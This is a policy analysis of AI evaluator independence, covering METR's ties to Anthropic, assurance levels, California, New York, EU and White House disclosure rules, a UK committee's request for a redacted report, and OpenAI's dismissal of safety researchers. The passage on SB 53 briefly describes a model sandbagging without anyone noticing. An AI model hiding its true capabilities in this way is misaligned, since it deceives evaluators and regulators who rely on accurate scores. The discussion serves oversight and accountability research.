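As an evaluator, METR avoids some conflicts of interest but not others. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not.

Gyges thinks the most serious objection concerns METR's social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR's staff would probably fail the independence rules for financial auditors.

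Money is another concern. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million through a program at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, which the grantmaker Coefficient Giving funded. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects the donors expected the money to reach METR, but concedes this is impossible to prove.

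Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors.

Free use of a model is less corrupting than cash because staff cannot spend it on themselves. But METR could not do much of its work without this access, so a developer could still apply pressure by threatening to withdraw it. Factories had similar power under the old system in Gujarat, where an auditor who displeased a factory could lose its business. Indirect funding from Anthropic investors is a smaller concern because it gives the company no obvious way to punish an unwelcome report.

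METR describes its work more modestly than Amodei's comparison does. It wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and that its priority was to develop the science of evaluations. It also wrote that its 2026 pilot with four companies was not designed to provide robust accountability. Gyges's criticism therefore applies more strongly to Anthropic's description of the arrangement than to METR's description of itself.

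METR has since contradicted Anthropic in public by finding it plausible that the company had crossed its own early warning threshold. That counts against the idea that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticize it. But Anthropic may have partly welcomed the finding, since it was preparing to sell shares at the time. Evidence of unusually fast progress worries regulators but may also appeal to investors. A finding that progress had stalled would have been a harder test of METR's independence.

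Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is a nonprofit that takes no cash from Anthropic, but an evaluator that uses Anthropic's equipment and offices depends on it operationally. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a consulting firm that became its commercial partner in 2025, and that relationship deserves at least as much scrutiny as METR's social ties.

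### Voluntary access as a first step

Defenders of voluntary access can argue that the field is not ready for compulsory audits. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A law that required audits now might reward evaluators for completing checklists. Voluntary projects let evaluators learn what to look for, and Anthropic's terms have improved during these projects, with its right to veto METR's reports replaced by a right to redact them.

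But the company keeps a lot of control. EconoTimes reports that redactions must fall within predefined categories, and that Anthropic decides which passages qualify. A developer can also refuse to take part. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to the British government's AI institute, which had tested some earlier Anthropic models.

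Voluntary access is a reasonable way to develop methods if governments later make the useful parts compulsory. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A proposal that left developers free to choose and dismiss their evaluators would not address the main problem the Gujarat experiment exposed.

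### Levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how much confidence an evaluator's report justifies. Financial auditing distinguishes two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, an accountant does relatively little checking and reports finding nothing to suggest that the figures are materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the accountant does enough work to state that the figures are right in all material respects.

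In January 2026 Miles Brundage and co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

Such a scale would help because claims about capability scores need different amounts of evidence. Confirming a released model's advertised score takes far less checking than ruling out a stronger unreleased model. If reports on both carried only the label "independent evaluation", readers might trust them equally.

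A high level of assurance would not make up for a conflict of interest. An evaluator could see every record and still soften its conclusions to keep its access, so a report should list the evaluator's financial and operational ties to the developer alongside the assurance level.

### What the rules require

Four sets of rules cover some of the largest developers. None of them requires a developer to publish every capability score.

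| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Is withholding a true result a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Only if it makes a required report or a statement about catastrophic risk misleading |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Probably as in California |
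| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Enforcement powers began August 2, 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if the Commission has formally asked for it |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments | Auditors the companies hire | None under the Accord | No |

#### California and New York

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators.

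SB 53 also partly covers unreleased models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These summaries are not public, and the duty does not cover ordinary benchmark scores.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer runs ten tests of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and one produces an alarming result. If the developer published only the other nine and declared the risk low, its statement could be misleading even though every published score was true. But a developer that left its strongest internal model off a chart of general progress would probably not break the law, because the chart is not a statement about catastrophic risk.

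An exception covers statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. It would probably protect a developer whose model had sandbagged without anyone noticing. But as methods for restoring hidden performance improve, developers may find it harder to argue that it was reasonable to publish a low score without trying any of them.

Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they must publish. If they do, they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator can later compare the two versions.

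A $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million, so even the smallest company subject to these duties might find a single fine cheaper than a delayed release.

New York's RAISE Act broadly follows California's approach but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. An office with specialist staff could notice gaps that an attorney general who waits for complaints would miss.

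#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that could pose systemic risks. They can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or in some other way.

The code addresses several of the problems with capability scores. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to use strong elicitation, including measures that reduce the risk of sandbagging, and to give the AI Office a report on each covered model. They must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator after a proper search. Because developers choose these evaluators, the conflict of interest remains.

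The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer that answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, up to a maximum of €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover. These powers make the EU's rules the strongest of the four against selective disclosure, but the Commission has to know what to ask for. A request for every evaluation of a named model would be much harder to evade than a request for those the developer considers relevant.

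Unreleased models are a weak point in the Act, which applies mainly to models on the European market. Its introductory text makes an exception for models that a company uses purely internally, if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that the exception covers a model that only helps its researchers. The Commission could answer that the model is essential to the company's products because it helps build them.

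#### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

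Each company will therefore have hired its own auditor a month before the standards are due. This resembles the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat. The standards could still help if they specified what auditors must see and publish, but outsiders may not be able to judge the standards. Semafor reported in September that the administration had declined to publish an earlier AI security framework.

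The commitments are voluntary, so breaking one carries no penalty under the Accord. If a company falsely told customers that it had kept its commitments, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the statement as deceptive under ordinary consumer law.

#### Securities law

Companies that sell shares to the public have another reason not to withhold bad results. Under US law, investors can sue over a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares, if it omits a material fact that the rules require or without which the rest would be misleading. A company that boasted of its AI's progress while hiding a major failure would take a legal risk. But in 2024 the Supreme Court decided that pure silence does not violate the main rule against securities fraud. Securities law is also meant to protect investors' money, so it would rarely punish a developer for making a model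 look less dangerous than it is unless the omission mattered to the share price.

### A parliamentary request for the unredacted report

None of these rules gave the public the evidence Anthropic had removed from METR's November assessment of its pace. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full version. In September, the committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) had already listed possible questions for the companies, including whether the law should require safety tests before release.

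Anthropic refused on December 4. White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the missing material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

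Byrne replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that even if the material should be kept from the public, Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee with a duty to examine the risks.

This answers Anthropic's stated reason well, because rivals would learn nothing from a document that stayed confidential, and Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR. The company could still reasonably worry about leaks, and politicians without technical staff might struggle to interpret evidence that puzzled METR's researchers. The committee could reduce both problems by letting a few security-cleared specialists read the report in a secure room.

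The committee can order people to produce documents, but it would struggle to enforce an order against a company whose records are in the United States. In 2018 another Commons committee ordered an American software executive who was visiting London to hand over copies of internal Facebook emails that a California court had sealed. It obtained them and then published about 250 pages. A determined committee can therefore get documents from abroad, but the publication also gives companies a reason to doubt promises of confidentiality.

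A committee of the US Congress would have more power, since Anthropic and METR are both American organizations. It could subpoena the unredacted report from either, and a private confidentiality agreement would not normally excuse a refusal. The report would show what METR saw and what Anthropic removed, but not what METR had no access to. To find omitted scores, the committee would also have to demand the underlying test records and question the staff who made them.

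### Employees who disclose

Employees can reveal a withheld result without waiting for an official request, but the law protects only some of them. SB 53 protects staff at frontier developers who assess or manage critical safety risks. The developer may not retaliate against them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk posed by the developer, or a violation of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act.

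Outside evaluators and journalists are not on that list, so an employee who told METR that the company had dropped an embarrassing benchmark would get little protection from SB 53. The law would not cover many other cases of selective disclosure either, because they are misleading but neither illegal nor a danger to life. It also does not protect AI systems that report problems, which could matter in an organization where AI does most of the testing.

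A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain employees' positions can be. Around the last week of September 2026, the company dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of July's Hugging Face hack. Korbak was METR's technical contact for that investigation.

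OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules on confidential information. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), a spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed this. The company later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it also denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

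The researchers gave a different account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), and in separate posts. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said that communicating with METR was his job. The letter argues that internal policies were still being developed during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them.

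The other two cases are different. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the account for recruiting, had asked the company to remove her access, and, when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing materials and believed senior staff supported the work.

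Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the specific violations and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. A company can have good grounds to dismiss someone who shares secrets without permission, even with a trusted evaluator. But whichever account is right, other employees who do not know what they may tell an evaluator are safest saying very little.

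The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. OpenAI did not do so, and in November it named METR as one of four organizations for embedded assessments. The researchers had also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research partly does this with its list of approved contacts.
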